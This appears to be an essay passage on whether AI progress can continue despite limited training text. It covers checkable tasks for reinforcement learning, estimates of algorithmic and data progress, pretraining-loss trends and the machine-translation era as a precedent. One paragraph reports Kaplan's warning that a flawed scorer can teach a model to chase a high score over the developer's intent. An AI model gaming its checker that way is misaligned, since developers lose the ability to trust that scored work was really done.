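If a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, checking whether an attempt is correct gives 0.88 bits of information on average. If only one attempt in a thousand is correct, the average is 0.011 bits, so the developer has to generate far more attempts to get the same amount of information. If the model never succeeds, the verdicts contain nothing it can use. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve sometimes and a reliable way to check its answers.

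Villalobos and colleagues pointed to mathematics, programming and games as the areas where training on synthetic data works, but were less sure that it would work for ordinary language. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and the rules determined who had won. AlphaGeometry trained only on synthetic geometry problems. A translation, however, has no single correct answer for a program to check.

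Developers now do much of this after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that the loss from pretraining doesn't reflect any of what a model learns in this later stage. Kaplan, who had worked on translation scaling laws with Gordon and Duh, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. A Chinese article on the essay, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with capability measured on an index that combines many benchmarks:

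| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the pretraining loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, with equal losses and scores of 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Much of the progress in those years therefore didn't need better prediction of human text. Not all of this progress came from training on checkable tasks, because reinforcement learning also teaches models to be helpful, and o1 and o3 reason at length before they answer.

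A checker can also be wrong. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of tasks, and Kaplan warned that a flaw in the scoring of even one task can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing what the developer wanted. In the multiplication example, a checker that accepted any three-digit number would also have kept 398.

### Where recent progress has come from

A fixed supply of text lasts longer if developers learn to get more out of it. Researchers call such gains algorithmic progress, and usually measure them by how much less computation it takes to reach a given level of ability.

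Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, the method can also compare models that had no benchmarks in common. The leading models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

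To separate computation from everything else, Ho and colleagues assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where F is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and b covers all other improvements. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

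e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, just over half of the yearly improvement would have happened without any growth in training computation. But the estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50, because k is in the exponent. The three families separately give factors of about 5, 4 and 20.

b covers everything except the amount of computation, so it includes better training text as well as better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two. They took a published recipe for building a model and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Six years of better data had cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better models had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were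 largely independent, so newer text helped old models about as much as new ones.

The gain from data probably came from a better choice of text rather than more of it. Even the 2019 collection had about 9 billion tokens, and the largest of these training runs needed only about 6 billion at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had argued the same from experience in the field, naming only a few new algorithms that had a large effect. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that data quality may explain most of the progress, but warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions can alter the estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

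Patel and Han's two factors together give a 44-fold improvement in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, much less than the six-fold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated. Part of the difference must be that Patel and Han left out reinforcement learning. Their models were also tiny, trained with about a ten-millionth of the computation of a large modern training run. They cautioned that small models benefit most from carefully chosen text, and that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

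Patel and Han's result isn't very reassuring about a data wall, because a developer can keep choosing better text from the same web only up to a point. They noted that if synthetic data can't extend the supply, the main source of pretraining progress will stall. They had not tested synthetic data, but said they had no particular reason to expect it to fail.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* is more optimistic. It argues that progress in software doesn't depend on ever larger training sets, because such progress by definition means getting the same ability from less computation and less data. This is true of methods that learn more from each page, but less clearly true if most of the measured progress came from picking better pages.

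Kaplan also credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource, because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

That figure allows a rough check on the forecast. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that an efficient training run with C operations uses √(20/6 × C) tokens, which is 18 trillion for 10²⁶ operations. At the forecast's growth rate of 2.4-fold a year from 2024, training sets would have reached 58 trillion tokens by 2026. So training sets may be growing more slowly than forecast, in which case the text would last longer. However, Patel and Han say that developers now train some leading models on far more text than the efficient amount, with up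 to 100 times as many tokens per parameter. At that extreme, the same computation would process 180 trillion tokens, some of them repeated or synthetic. Without knowing how much text the developers used, one can't say which estimate is closer to the true number.

There is better evidence that pretraining had not stalled by late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, interpreted the data the same way. Anthropic's losses, measured on different text, also fell faster in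 2026. They fell from 0.279 in early 2025 to 0.237 for its best public model and 0.225 for an internal one, according to 机器之心.

Under a power law with fixed methods, more text alone can't cause a sudden acceleration like this, so something else probably changed, but the published figures don't show what. OpenAI's test also measures only how well a model predicts code, and models may have improved faster at predicting code than other writing.

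### The statistical era as a precedent

Saphra and colleagues argued in 2023 that the statistical era was the first era of large language models, which they date from Och's 2005 talk presenting Google's curve. One of them was in the audience and recalled established academics panicking and doctoral students despairing over their unfinished dissertations, much as researchers did after ChatGPT appeared. In both eras, they wrote, each further step in quality required about doubling the text, so the groups with the most text and computers won wherever text was plentiful. They also expected even English to count as a language with little text once models were large enough.

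They took comfort from what happened later in the first era. Large commercial systems led the competitions for translation into English until 2013, when an academic group with modest hardware won clearly, using Heafield's software. By then, doubling the text again meant doubling the cost of the machines, and companies had looked for quicker gains elsewhere. This precedent applies imperfectly to language models, because the computation behind the leading ones has been doubling in less than a year, much faster than hardware gets cheaper. A university that waits for prices to fall will take longer to catch up than the academic group did in 2013.

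Another of their lessons is that "Progress is not continuous". A decade of steady gains from larger phrase-based systems ended abruptly when neural networks took over, and they argued that a new method can change the slope of the curve as well as its height. The translation record offers stronger evidence for the abrupt change than for a change in slope. Neural systems improved faster with more text over some ranges, but when Bansal and colleagues replaced part of one neural network with an older design, the curve's exponent stayed the same.

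Language models may already have had a smaller jump of this kind. Extending the trend in capabilities forward from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's capabilities, probably because developers began releasing models that reason before answering. Ho and colleagues also found that progress nearly doubled in speed starting in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This is only moderate evidence, because their test wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on artificial data that had none.

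The comparison between machine translation and language models is weakest on the supply of text. When translation researchers ran short of parallel text, they had about a thousand times as much monolingual text, and much of the later progress came from learning to use it. Language models already train on monolingual text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole web, including private platforms, has about 3,100 trillion tokens, only six times as much as the searchable part. They estimate that all images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and all video to 1,350 trillion, and think that these aren't enough to prevent a shortage either.

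Today's language models are already neural networks, so their developers can't repeat the gain that machine translation got from replacing phrase tables and n-gram counts with neural networks. A better kind of model may exist, but nobody can estimate its benefit from the size of that earlier gain.

The curves are also hard to compare, because the statistical ones show BLEU and most of today's show loss, sometimes on a company's private text. A model can have a lower loss than another and still be worse at nearly everything users care about, as GPT-4.5 and o3 illustrate. Saphra and colleagues expected evaluation to get harder as models improve, because the remaining errors are subtler, and they had seen this happen with BLEU.

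Translation researchers used their evaluation score, BLEU, for training. Och's method adjusted the weights in a phrase-based system to make BLEU as high as possible on a set of test translations. This loosely resembles reinforcement learning with a checker, but it set only a small number of weights, and a person had to translate every sentence first. A program that runs code or verifies a proof can check any number of new attempts without a human answer to compare them with. Builders of statistical translators had no such checker, so we can learn little from their experience about how much models can gain from training data produced this way.
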